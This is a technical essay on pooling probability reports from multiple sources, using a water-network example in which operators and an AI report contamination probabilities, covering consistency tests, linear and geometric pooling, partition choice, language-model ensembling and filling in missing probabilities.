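Any two of these reports fit one distribution. The operators' and the AI's reports, for instance, fit a distribution that gives 0.5 each to "only valve 2 is open" and "only valve 2 is closed". But valves 1 and 3 are then always in the same position, which contradicts the contractor's report. No distribution fits all three reports, because at least two of the three valves must be in the same position. Physicists use the same example to study measurements that they can make in pairs but not all at once. *Is contextuality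 about the identity of random variables?* (2019) attributes it to Specker, and *Quantum realism and quantum surrealism* (2012) points out that this kind of problem requires at least three variables.

*The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) gives a condition that works for any collection of events. It compares two lists of these events, K and L, on which an event may appear more than once. If every possible situation belongs to at least as many events on L as on K, the probabilities on K must add up to no more than those on L. The probabilities fit one distribution exactly when this holds for every such pair of lists.

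For the valves, let K contain "1 and 2 differ", "2 and 3 differ" and "1 and 3 differ", and let L contain the certain event twice. At most two pairs can differ at once, so under any single distribution the probabilities on K add up to at most 2. The three sources each give their event probability 1, for a total of 3, so no single distribution fits them all. If the sources were equally confident, each could give its event a probability of at most 2/3.

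Butterley and colleagues give an exact test for reports on the three pairs, provided that every two reports fit. It uses the expression

1 − P(1) − P(2) − P(3) + P(1 and 2) + P(1 and 3) + P(2 and 3),

where P(1) is the probability that valve 1 is open, P(1 and 2) the probability that valves 1 and 2 are both open, and so on. If a common distribution exists, this equals the probability that all three valves are in the same position. Here it is 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5. In general, the expression must be between 0 and 1, and must stay there if one swaps "open" and "closed" for any of the valves.

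When overlaps between sources form a loop, every two sources can fit together even though no single distribution fits them all. Vorob'ev's theorem (1962) identifies when fit between every two sources guarantees that all of them fit one distribution. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) prove in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* that this guarantee holds exactly when the sets of variables have the running intersection property. This property means that the sources can be ordered so that all the variables a source shares with earlier ones belong to a single earlier source.

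Sources that report on valves 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 have this property. In the loop, the contractor shares valve 1 with the operators and valve 3 with the AI, but neither the operators nor the AI covers both valves. Reordering the sources does not give the loop this property.

The property is sufficient because the sources can be merged one at a time. The variables that a new source shares with the merged distribution all appear in one earlier source. The new source agrees with that earlier source on the probabilities of these variables, so it also agrees with the merged distribution and can be merged into it.

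Atserias and Kolaitis also describe a quick test, known as Graham's algorithm. It repeatedly deletes any variable that only one source covers, and any source whose remaining variables are all covered by another source. The property holds if nothing is left at the end. The loop of valves fails the test because neither kind of deletion is possible.

Without the property, some reports that fit in pairs don't all fit together, while others do, so one has to run the linear program on all of them. The property also works for sources that give sets of probabilities instead of exact ones, according to *Information algebras in the theory of imprecise probabilities* (2021). Cardona and colleagues leave open whether there is a clear general condition for three or more sources with arbitrary algebras, like the one for two.

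### What a fit or a clash allows one to conclude

Compatible sources can be merged into one distribution that keeps every number either source gave. Keeping the numbers is not always the best use of the evidence, however. If the operators and the AI share a prior of 0.1 for F and each reach 0.3 on independent evidence, the merged distribution keeps 0.3, but multiplying the prior odds by both likelihood ratios gives a probability of 0.62.

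A fit also doesn't show that the translation between the AI's concepts and the operators' is right. Suppose m₁ actually indicates a harmless change in the source water, but the operators wrongly believe that it occurs only with contamination. The AI's 0.2 for m₁ still fits the operators' 0.3 for contamination, and the merged distribution gives 0.2 to contamination with m₁, which never happens. If a translation treats every overlap as possible, any two coherent sources will fit, because multiplying the probabilities of their cells always gives a joint distribution. A fit is therefore evidence for a translation only to the extent that the translation rules out overlaps. Andrews similarly points out that a single model can be perfectly coherent and still have terrible beliefs.

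When the two sets of probabilities conflict, it makes sense to run the linear program on each set separately first, since language models' own probabilities are often incoherent. Small conflicts may mean little, because even the most consistent models in Potash's tests were slightly incoherent.

If each source is coherent by itself, the next step is to check the translation against past alarms. If a reliable laboratory test found no contamination in some cases where m₁ occurred, the link is below 1, and correcting it might remove the clash. If contamination was present every time m₁ occurred, over a large number of alarms, the operators and the AI probably disagree about the water itself, and they need a pooling rule.

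## Choosing how finely to divide events before pooling

If the operators and the AI disagree about the water itself, they have to decide how much detail to pool. Suppose both give probabilities to three cells: microbial contamination (a), purely chemical contamination (b) and clean water (c). They can pool over all three, or they can merge a and b into F, contamination of either kind, and pool over F and c. With equal weights, the results are:

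| | a | b | c | F (a or b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear pool over three cells | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pool over three cells | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Either pool over F and c | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both sides give contamination a probability of 0.5. Linear pooling keeps that figure at either level of detail, but geometric pooling keeps it only if one merges a and b before pooling. People also change their own probabilities when a form lists more categories, but here the sources' probabilities stay the same and the change comes from the pooling.

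### Why splitting a cell lowers its geometric pool

Let p_j be the share of F's probability that the operators give to its part j, and q_j the share that the AI gives to it. The operators divide F into shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the AI into 0.2 and 0.8. If w is the operators' weight, the geometric averages of F's parts, before rescaling, add up to

P₁(F)^w · P₂(F)^(1−w) · D, where D = Σ p_j^w · q_j^(1−w).

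If F were not split, its average would be the same expression without D. A weighted geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic average with the same weights, so each term of D is at most w · p_j + (1 − w) · q_j. These upper bounds add up to 1, so D is at most 1. It equals 1 only if both sources divide F in the same proportions, and it falls to 0 if each source puts all of F's probability on parts that the other rules out.

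In the example, D = √(0.8 · 0.2) + √(0.2 · 0.8) = 0.8. This lowers F's unscaled average from 0.5 to 0.4, while c stays at 0.5. Rescaling gives F a probability of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.444.

Milder disagreement has less effect. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two people who both give rain a probability of 0.5, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks the reverse. D is then 0.94, and the pooled probability of rain falls only to 0.485. But the effect can compound when events are divided by more details. If there are ten independent yes-or-no questions about what a contaminant would be like, and the operators give "yes" a probability of 0.8 on each while the AI gives it 0.2, then D is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the pooled probability of contamination drops to about 0.10.

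The effect of splitting a cell depends on how much it loses compared with the others. If one also splits c, and the sources disagree as much about its parts, the two factors cancel. This happens whenever both sources consider a detail independent of F. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example in which two agents agree that two events are independent. One agent assigns the events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other assigns them 0.8 and 0.6. Geometric pooling gives the first event a probability of 2/3, whether one pools over that event alone or over all four combinations.

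### When the lower figure is right

A drop to 0.444 looks like a defect, since neither source thinks contamination less likely than 0.5. But disagreement about the kind of contamination can be evidence against contamination of any kind. Suppose the operators and the AI started from the same prior of 0.25 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.5 for c, and then saw evidence that is independent given any one of the three cells. The correct method is to multiply their probabilities for each cell, divide by the prior and rescale:

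- a: 0.4 · 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.16
- b: 0.1 · 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.16
- c: 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5

The probability of contamination is therefore 0.32/0.82, or 0.39. The operators' evidence counts against b and the AI's against a, but neither counts against c. The same calculation over F and c would give 0.5, which is wrong here because the two sides' evidence is not independent given F alone. If the water were contaminated, both sides' evidence should tend to point to the same kind of contaminant.

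The assumptions behind a pooling rule therefore include how finely events are divided. Tammet and colleagues, who justify averaging probabilities for sources that describe alternative cases, also find a situation in which geometric pooling is exact. Two sources have independent evidence and a prior of 0.5, but each reports twice the log-odds its evidence justifies, such as odds of 16:1 instead of 4:1. Geometric pooling averages the two log-odds. This halves each one, which removes the exaggeration, and adds the results, which is the correct way to combine independent evidence.

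Geometric pooling also suits two samples that may overlap. If one test run found 12 failures in 20 tasks and another found 18 in 20, the geometric pool of the resulting distributions for the failure rate is the same as the distribution from 15 failures in 20 tasks. Multiplying the distributions would treat the runs as 30 failures in 40 separate tasks.

Tammet and colleagues also prove that on a yes-or-no question, the equally weighted average (linear pooling), geometric pooling and upco (multiplicative pooling) always fall on the same side of 0.5. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the three rules give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63 respectively. Someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 would therefore do the same under all three. After a split, the rules can fall on opposite sides of 0.5. If the operators gave 0.42, 0.10 and 0.48 to the three cells and the AI gave 0.10, 0.42 and 0.48, the probability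 of contamination (the first two cells combined) would be 0.52 under linear pooling and 0.46 under geometric pooling over the three cells.

### Marginalisation

A pooling rule has the marginalisation property if it gives an event such as F the same probability whether one pools over the fine cells and then adds up the results, or adds up each source's probabilities for F and then pools. The answer therefore doesn't depend on how finely a form divides the possibilities.

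The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that this property and unanimity together imply linear pooling when there are at least three cells. Unanimity requires the pool to match the sources when they agree about everything. Without it, a rule could mix a fixed distribution into the average.

The reason is that under marginalisation, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the sources' probabilities for that event (a condition known as independence). Write G(x) for the pooled probability of an event to which the operators and the AI give the pair of probabilities x. One can show that the same function G serves for every event. If two cells exclude each other, their pooled probabilities must add up, so

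G(x + y) = G(x) + G(y).

The only functions that satisfy this condition and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums of the two sources' numbers, and unanimity makes the weights add up to one. The third cell is necessary because it takes up the remaining probability, which lets x and y vary separately. With only two cells, x determines y, and geometric pooling also satisfies the condition.

### Updating before or after pooling

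A rival property concerns new evidence. Suppose a laboratory test rules out chemical contamination. One could update the existing pool, or have both sources update and then pool their new probabilities. A rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same result. In the example, they give these probabilities for microbial contamination:

| | Pool, then rule out b | Rule out b, then pool |
|---|---|---|
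| Linear | 0.333 | 0.306 |
| Geometric | 0.286 | 0.286 |

Updating on evidence multiplies each cell's probability by its likelihood L, the probability of the evidence given that cell, and then rescales the results. If both sources agree on L, their geometric average contains L^w · L^(1−w) = L, so updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. Genest proves in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling is the only rule with this property for evidence with a shared likelihood. Upco shares the property only when the evidence rules cells out entirely. With a less certain laboratory test, updating before pooling with Upco squares L and so counts one result twice.

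The requirement of a shared likelihood limits how coarse the partition can be. Given contamination, the operators put the chance that the test will rule out b at 0.8, and the AI puts it at 0.2. They agree on the likelihood of the test result in each of the three cells but not in F as a whole. A geometric pool over F and c therefore loses the property for this test. To keep it, the partition must separate whatever the expected evidence separates.

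Linear pooling gives two different answers because updating the pool changes the sources' weights. Howard Raiffa proved that the update multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source had given to the evidence, then rescales the weights. The operators gave "not b" a probability of 0.9 and the AI gave it 0.6, so equal weights become 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging the updated probabilities with these new weights gives 0.333, the same as updating the pool.

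Elkin and Pettigrew think this shift may be desirable. They imagine two equally expert racegoers. One thought a horse had probably won the day before, and the other thought it had probably lost. A newspaper then reports that it won, so the first now has the better record and arguably deserves more weight. This defence is convincing if each weight is the probability that the source's view is the right one, because the shift is then an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. It is less convincing if the weights summarise hundreds of earlier forecasts, because one more result should hardly change them.

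According to Pennock and Wellman, Genest proved that a pooling rule can satisfy marginalisation, external Bayesianity and unanimity together only if one source dictates the result. Most of this conflict follows from the results above. Only linear pooling satisfies both marginalisation and unanimity, and Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool that gives both sources some weight commutes with updating only if the sources agree either on the probability of the evidence or on the probability of the event given that evidence.

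External Bayesianity matters more when an AI works with a fixed list of events and receives test results all day, because without it the AI's probabilities depend on when it last pooled. Marginalisation matters more when people keep adding categories to the list, because it prevents those additions from changing the answer.

### When details reveal an unreliable source

In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) object that marginalisation wastes information. In their example, Mr X wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and asks two professors he does not know. He suspects that many professors are eccentric, so he also asks them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial.

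| | New Jersey | California | Nixon is an extraterrestrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor P | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Professor Q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

If Mr X sees only the answers about residence, equal weights seem sensible and give New Jersey a probability of 0.875. Once he sees the last column, he should give P a weight of 1 and Q a weight of 0, which gives 0.85. The difference is small here, but the second professor could have been far off about the residence as well. Similarly, in the water network, an AI's 0.5 for contamination might look reasonable until a breakdown shows that nearly all of that probability is for seawater, even though the city is far inland.

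One can reply that marginalisation only requires the two levels to agree for a given set of weights. Mr X can use the detailed answers to choose weights of 1 and 0 without changing the linear pooling rule, which will then give 0.85 at either level.

I think this reply is only a partial defence of marginalisation, because it supports the averaging step but not the whole procedure.

The weights now depend on answers about extraterrestrials, so the final probability for New Jersey does too. The reply also doesn't help anyone who receives only the merged numbers. So it is better to collect the detailed probabilities first, use them to judge the sources, and then merge cells. Even then, the detailed probabilities can mislead. Kyburg and Pittarelli admit that people who believe in extraterrestrials might be especially good at keeping track of celebrities they take for extraterrestrials.

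The same detail affects geometric pooling much more. Each professor assigns probability zero to every cell that the other considers possible, so D is 0 and the pool does not exist. Geometric pooling over residence alone would give New Jersey a probability of 0.877.

### Choosing a partition for a decision

Pooling over the common refinement often means supplying probabilities that neither source gave, and a geometric pool is sensitive to those numbers. Pooling only over coarser events that both sources assessed avoids this problem, but it can hide a difference that matters.

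Suppose that if nobody acts, microbial contamination will cost the city 100 and chemical contamination will cost it 10. The expected value of waiting is then

- for the operators, −(0.4 · 100 + 0.1 · 10) = −41;
- for the AI, −(0.1 · 100 + 0.4 · 10) = −14.

The AI and the operators both give contamination a probability of 0.5, so pooling over F and c would hide this difference. If closing a valve costs 25 and prevents all the damage, the operators would close it and the AI would wait. Under the linear pool over three cells, waiting has an expected value of −27.5, so closing the valve is better. Under the geometric pool, the expected value is −24.4, so waiting is better.

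A third option is to use the coarsest partition that fixes the value of every available act:

1. Start with the common refinement.
2. For each cell, list the value of every act if that cell is true.
3. Merge the cells whose lists are identical.

The expected value of each act then depends only on the probabilities of the merged cells. With any coarser partition, the cell probabilities would not determine the expected value of some act. With costs of 100 and 10, a and b stay separate. If each kind of contamination costs 55, and closing the valve prevents either, one should merge a and b.

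Merging a and b into F only saves work under linear pooling, but it can change the decision under geometric pooling. With costs of 55, waiting has an expected value of −27.5 under the geometric pool over F and c, so closing the valve is better. Under the geometric pool over a, b and c, waiting has an expected value of −24.4, so waiting is better, even though the distinction between a and b doesn't affect any outcome.

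The weakness of this method is that the partition depends on which acts are on the list. Suppose someone adds the option of telling people to boil their water, which costs 20 and prevents only the damage from microbes. The values of the acts now differ between a and b, so one has to separate them again:

| | a | b | c | Expected value, geometric pool over three cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −55 | −55 | 0 | −24.4 |
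| Close the valve | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Tell people to boil water | −20 | −75 | −20 | −32.2 |

The new option is the worst of the three, but adding it has put waiting ahead of closing the valve. Fixing the partition in advance for every act the AI might have to consider can prevent such reversals. Linear pooling avoids them altogether, because it values waiting at −27.5 with or without the split.

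### Group preferences that reverse as detail is added

Linear pooling loses this advantage if the sources have different values as well as different probabilities. *Bayesian group agents and two modes of aggregation* (2003) distinguishes two ways to combine both. Ex ante aggregation combines the sources' expected utilities directly. Ex post aggregation combines their probabilities and utilities separately, then calculates the group's expected utilities from the results.

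Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) show in *Flipping and ex post aggregation* that ex post aggregation can reverse a group's preference when its members analyse the same situation in more detail, even though no member's own preference changes. The group's preference may keep flipping as they add more detail.

For this to be a fair test, the detailed analysis must agree with the coarse one. Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, requires each member to keep the same probabilities for the coarse states and the same expected utilities for the coarse acts. In one of Hild's examples, a board of directors is considering a factory in Europe, and each director starts with a single value for owning it. A more detailed model separates owning the factory while the euro rises from owning it while the euro does not. In that model, the director's original value combines their probabilities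 for the exchange rate with their values for each case.

Ex post aggregation can reverse a preference because it averages the two parts of that compound separately. Suppose the operators expect microbial contamination and think it the more costly kind, while the AI expects chemical contamination and thinks that the more costly kind:

| | Probabilities of a and b | Costs of a and b | Expected cost of waiting |
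|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.4 and 0.1 | 100 and 10 | 41 |
| AI | 0.1 and 0.4 | 10 and 100 | 41 |
| Separate averages | 0.25 and 0.25 | 55 and 55 | 27.5 |

If closing the valve costs 30, both members would close it. At the coarse level, each gives contamination a probability of 0.5 and an average cost of 82, so the group's expected cost of waiting is 41 and it closes the valve too. At the detailed level, the separate averages give an expected cost of waiting of 27.5, so the group waits even though both members would rather close the valve.

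Hild proves in *Stable Aggregation of Preferences* that every ex post rule that respects unanimous preferences is unstable in this way. If the rule also ranks any two acts without regard to the other acts available, there is an infinite series of reversals. Ex ante aggregation can be stable, but a theorem that Hild credits to Philippe Mongin restricts it. If a two-person group maximises expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences, the members must have either the same probabilities or essentially the same utilities.

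An AI that adopts its operators' values meets that condition. Linear pooling of the probabilities then gives the average of the two sides' expected values. In the valve example with costs of 100 and 10, the pool's −27.5 is halfway between −41 and −14. Ex post and ex ante aggregation therefore give the same result, and dividing events more finely cannot reverse it as long as the values remain shared. This is another reason to pool over a partition that fixes the value of every act. Over F and c, the two sides could not share a value for contamination, because its average cost would be 82 under the operators' probabilities and 28 under the AI's.

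### Combining language models with different vocabularies

People who combine language models also have to choose a level of detail. Models with different vocabularies, the lists of tokens they can write, divide text in different places. One might write "contaminated" as a single token, and another as "contam" followed by "inated". Their next-token probabilities are then for different events, so one cannot pool them directly.

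The models do share the text that their tokens spell out. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains how a model over tokens defines probabilities for strings of characters. A string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. If a model gives 0.30 to the single token "contaminated" and 0.02 to the sequence "contam", "inated", it gives the word 0.32. Applying the same method to bytes, the units in which computers store text, gives all the models the same set of possible next symbols.

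The conversion can be slow. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that an exact method took several hours on 40 test examples, while an ordinary evaluation took a few minutes. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an approximation when combining models with different vocabularies.

Even with a shared alphabet, one can pool the probabilities of each next symbol or of whole texts. Chan and colleagues show the difference using GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They wanted completions that were probable after both prompts, so they multiplied the two sets of probabilities. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They compared the scores of 200 completions with the model's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation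 was 0.96 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole texts and 0.09 when they multiplied token by token.

This happens for the same reason that the probability of contamination fell. A first word is a coarse event that covers every text beginning with it. Pooling whole texts lowers the probability of a first word if the two prompts make different continuations likely. Pooling one token at a time leaves out this reduction, so a bland opening such as "a" gets too high a probability.

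Averaging token by token also differs from averaging whole texts, but for a different reason, which is that averaging does not commute with updating. The words already written are evidence, and averaging whole texts shifts weight towards the model that gave those words a higher probability, while averaging each next token with fixed weights does not.

Chan and colleagues approximate a pool over whole texts by generating several texts in parallel. They weight each partial text to correct for the error of working step by step, and periodically replace low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4 on tasks such as school mathematics, database queries and sorting words. Rules that favour agreement, such as the product of the probabilities or their minimum, generally did better than the best single model. The main exception was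 a multiple-choice test, where pooling helped little.

Their measure is the probability that the pool gives to correct answers, and averaging could not have done better on it than the best model. "The answer is correct" is an event, so by marginalisation a linear pool gives it the average of the models' probabilities. A geometric pool can give it a higher probability than any of the models does. Suppose c in this section's first table is the right answer to a question, and a and b are wrong answers. Each model gives c a probability of 0.5, but the geometric pool gives it 0.556, because the models disagree about the probabilities of the wrong answers.

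Always choosing the pool's most probable answer would make the comparison less one-sided. Suppose both models give the right answer a probability of 0.4, but each gives the remaining 0.6 to a different wrong answer. Each model's most probable answer is then wrong. Their average gives 0.4 to the right answer and 0.3 to each wrong one, so the pool's most probable answer is right.

Multiplying probabilities also seems to depend more on matching events correctly than averaging them does. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) tested two rough ways of matching tokens across vocabularies. Both worked well overall for averaging the models' probabilities, but failed catastrophically in some cases for multiplying them. This is probably because a mismatch can give a good token a probability near zero in one model. Multiplying then nearly rules the token out, while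 averaging still keeps half of the other model's probability for it.

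## Filling in probabilities that a source never gave

Pooling over a partition requires a probability from each source for every cell, and operators who judge only one or two events leave some cells blank. Their other answers sometimes determine a missing probability, but more often they only limit it to a range. Anyone who then picks a value from that range attributes to the operators an opinion they never expressed.

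### When other answers fix the missing one

In the earlier alarm example, the AI gives 0.1 to contamination, 0.4 to harmless change and 0.5 to a false reading. The operators give 0.2 to contamination and 0.6 to harmless change, which leaves 0.2 for a false reading. Pettigrew bases a general requirement, Extension Invariance, on such cases. If there is exactly one coherent way to extend each source's credences to every event on anyone's agenda, pooling the original credences must give the same result as pooling the extended ones. With equal weights, linear pooling must therefore give 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35, whether or not the operators write down their 0.2.

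One might object that people who had considered more events might have given different answers. A climate scientist who assigns probabilities to narrow ranges of sea-level rise is probably a specialist. A generalist who did the same would have a specialist's evidence, and might then change the probability of the broad range too. Pettigrew accepts this but replies that Extension Invariance concerns what people's actual answers commit them to, not what they would have thought, and that stating a commitment openly adds no information.

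### The nearest coherent numbers

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed a method that works directly on whatever numbers the sources report. Their Coherent Approximation Principle selects the coherent assignment with the smallest total distance from all the reports. If x, y and z are the pooled probabilities of contamination, harmless change and a false reading, and one measures distance by squared differences, the total is

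(x − 0.1)² + (x − 0.2)² + (y − 0.4)² + (y − 0.6)² + (z − 0.5)²,

which one minimises subject to x + y + z = 1.

Without that constraint, the best values for x, y and z would be the averages of the available numbers, which are 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5. These add up to 1.15, so the method has to remove 0.15. It lowers z twice as much as x or y because z has only one report, while x and y have two each. Subtracting 0.075 from z and 0.0375 from each of x and y gives 0.1125, 0.4625 and 0.425.

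If the operators add their implied 0.2, the answer changes to 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35. This is the linear pool, which squared distance always reproduces when coherent sources cover the same events. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the distance from a report q to a pooled number p as p log(p/q) − p + q, reproduces the geometric pool over a partition. The principle therefore generalises both rules, but it violates Extension Invariance, as do two simpler methods:

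| Method | False reading left blank | Blank filled with 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the available numbers, then rescale | 0.130, 0.435, 0.435 | 0.150, 0.500, 0.350 |
| Take geometric averages, then rescale | 0.125, 0.433, 0.442 | 0.149, 0.517, 0.334 |
| Nearest coherent numbers, squared distance | 0.1125, 0.4625, 0.425 | 0.150, 0.500, 0.350 |
| Nearest coherent numbers, Kullback-Leibler | 0.130, 0.449, 0.421 | 0.149, 0.517, 0.334 |

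The AI seems to have too much influence because it gave three probabilities and the operators gave only two. In the blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), Pettigrew therefore tries dividing each source's total distance by the number of events it reported. In this example, this gives 0.12, 0.48 and 0.40, which is closer but still wrong. Counting the lone report on a false reading twice gives a worse result of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

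Pettigrew later proved that no smooth measure of distance satisfies Extension Invariance. Filling a blank with the implied probability adds a term to the total distance. For the minimum to stay where it was, the new term must be flat at that point, which happens only where the pooled probability equals the implied one. The pooled probability would therefore have to match the one implied by the source that left the blank, however much the other source disagreed.

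### What the violation costs in accuracy

Pettigrew also argues that obeying Extension Invariance makes the pool more accurate. Suppose that either side may leave out its probability for a false reading. Under squared distance, the principle gives:

| Who states a probability for a false reading | Contamination | Harmless change | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
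| Only the AI | 0.1125 | 0.4625 | 0.425 |
| Only the operators | 0.1875 | 0.5375 | 0.275 |

A linear pool that obeys Extension Invariance gives the first row every time. The errors in the other two rows are equal and opposite, but they do not cancel in the Brier score, which Pettigrew uses. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, counting the true cell as 1 and the others as 0. If all four combinations of stating and omitting are equally likely, this constant answer has the better average score whichever cell is true.

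The advantage in this example is only about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 2. The argument also assumes that the pattern of blanks is unrelated to the numbers. An AI that always reports every cell, working with operators who often don't, will produce the "only the AI" row repeatedly. The principle then leans towards the AI, which improves the pool if the AI is the better judge. If the alarm is a false reading, that row scores 0.557, against 0.695 for the constant answer (lower scores are better).

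I am more worried that the principle lets a source gain influence by reporting numbers that its earlier ones already imply. If an AI reports 0.1 for contamination and then 0.9 for no contamination, the principle counts the same information twice.

### Judges who contradict themselves or stay silent

In practice, the principle has the advantage that it can be applied to almost any set of reports. In an earlier example, the operators gave only a probability of 0.2 for a real change in the water, and the AI gave only a probability of 0.3 that the water was not contaminated. Extension Invariance places no constraint here because neither number determines the rest. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.45 for a real change and 0.55 for no contamination. They also make the probability of a harmless change zero, which neither source suggested.

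It can also repair incoherent probabilities from a single source. If a model assigns 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of stock returns but 0.8167 to the two combined, the nearest coherent probabilities are about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) applies this idea to language models' beliefs and to merging experts' forecasts.

The main experiments are on people. In 2006, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, gave an example in which three judges each skip one event:

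| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average of available numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | none | 0.675 |
| q | 0.20 | none | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| p and q | none | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Each judge's probabilities are coherent, but the average for "p and q" is higher than the average for q. In the nearest coherent set of probabilities, p stays at 0.675, and q and "p and q" are both 0.15.

Finding these numbers exactly is slow for large panels. Predd and colleagues therefore group each compound event with its parts, so that no group has more than three events. Their program makes one group coherent at a time and cycles through the groups until the numbers settle. It took about 10 seconds to process 1,598 forecasts, while an earlier method took hours. The result may still break constraints that link several groups.

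Each step cannot worsen the Brier score, whatever happens. This is because the coherent assignments form a convex set that includes the actual outcome, written as ones and zeros, and moving a point to the nearest point in a convex set never takes it further from any member of the set. The guarantee is relative to the original forecasts, not to a plain average of them.

To test the method, Predd and colleagues used forecasts from five panels. Each person had judged 34 randomly chosen events, 10 of them basic and 24 compound, such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The table gives average Brier scores per event:

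| Panel | Original forecasts | Each judge made coherent | Average for each event | Nearest coherent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 business students, share prices | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| 31 students, economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| 29 basketball fans, one game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| 36 basketball fans, another game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
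| 17 Houston homeowners, property and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The method had the best score in every panel. Its lead over averaging was largest for share prices, probably because that panel drew on 30 basic events instead of 10, so two judges seldom assessed the same compound event. But the original forecasts on share prices and Houston did worse than answering 0.5 to every question, which scores 0.25, and the pooled forecasts on share prices did barely better than that.

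The results were less favourable to merging on a second measure, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not. A higher score means the probabilities better distinguish the two. On four of the five panels, making each judge coherent separately scored higher than merging the panel (0.210 against 0.202 for the homeowners, for instance). A good part of the benefit therefore comes from removing contradictions, which does not require pooling.

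Random allocation determined which probabilities were missing from these data, so the tests don't show how the method performs when people skip the events they know least about, as operators are likely to do. A 2008 paper by the same group, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, presents the method as a way to let experts choose which events to assess, and reports that its accuracy on real forecasts is competitive with that of other methods.

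Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used a much larger dataset of nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Giving some judges more weight than others made the pooled forecasts more accurate. *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* used election data of the same size and improved on the simple method in two other ways, by imposing fixed constraints and by correcting for psychological biases in people's estimates.

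The coherence of a source's probabilities can help to set its weight. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) reports improvements of up to 30% over an equally weighted average when more coherent forecasters get more weight. This may carry over to AI, since language models' answers also tend to be less accurate where they are inconsistent with one another.

### Measuring distance to everything a source might think

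One defect of squared distance is that minimizing it can reduce the probability of an unlikely event to zero. In *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments*, Jones (2011) considers three experts who each assess one cell of a three-cell partition, at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. The nearest coherent probabilities by squared distance are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The fall from 0.2 to 0 adds no more to the squared distance than a fall from 0.7 to 0.5, even though it makes the first event impossible. Jones prefers a distance that grows without limit as the pooled probability approaches 0 or 1, which keeps the first probability at about 0.1.

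Jones then argues that a reported number is a clue to a whole distribution that the expert has in mind, so one should compare the pool with every distribution that fits the report. Pettigrew examines a similar method. Suppose the operators report only a probability of 0.8 for contamination (X), the AI reports only a probability of 0.8 for harmless change (Y), and neither mentions a false reading (Z). The set of distributions over X, Y and Z that fit the operators' report runs from (0.8, 0.2, 0) to (0.8, 0, 0.2). The method selects the distribution with the smallest total distance to the two sources' sets. If a source's numbers determine its remaining probabilities, its set has only one member, so Extension Invariance holds automatically.

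But "closest to a set" is ambiguous. Measuring the distance to the nearest member gives 0.5, 0.5, 0, as if each source had put its remaining 0.2 on the other's favourite. Measuring the distance to the farthest member gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, as if each had put that 0.2 on Z. Pettigrew finds both answers too extreme, because nothing either source reported supports them.

### Extending each source by maximum entropy

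Pettigrew's own proposal fills the gaps before pooling:

1. For each source, find all the coherent distributions that agree with its reported numbers and its evidence.
2. Choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the cells.
3. Pool the chosen distributions with whatever rule one favours when every source has answered everything.

Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so without further evidence the second step divides any leftover probability evenly. The operators' distribution becomes 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and the AI's becomes 0.1, 0.8, 0.1. Their linear pool is 0.45, 0.45, 0.1. The proposal satisfies Extension Invariance because, when the probabilities a source gave determine the missing ones, there is only one way to fill them in.

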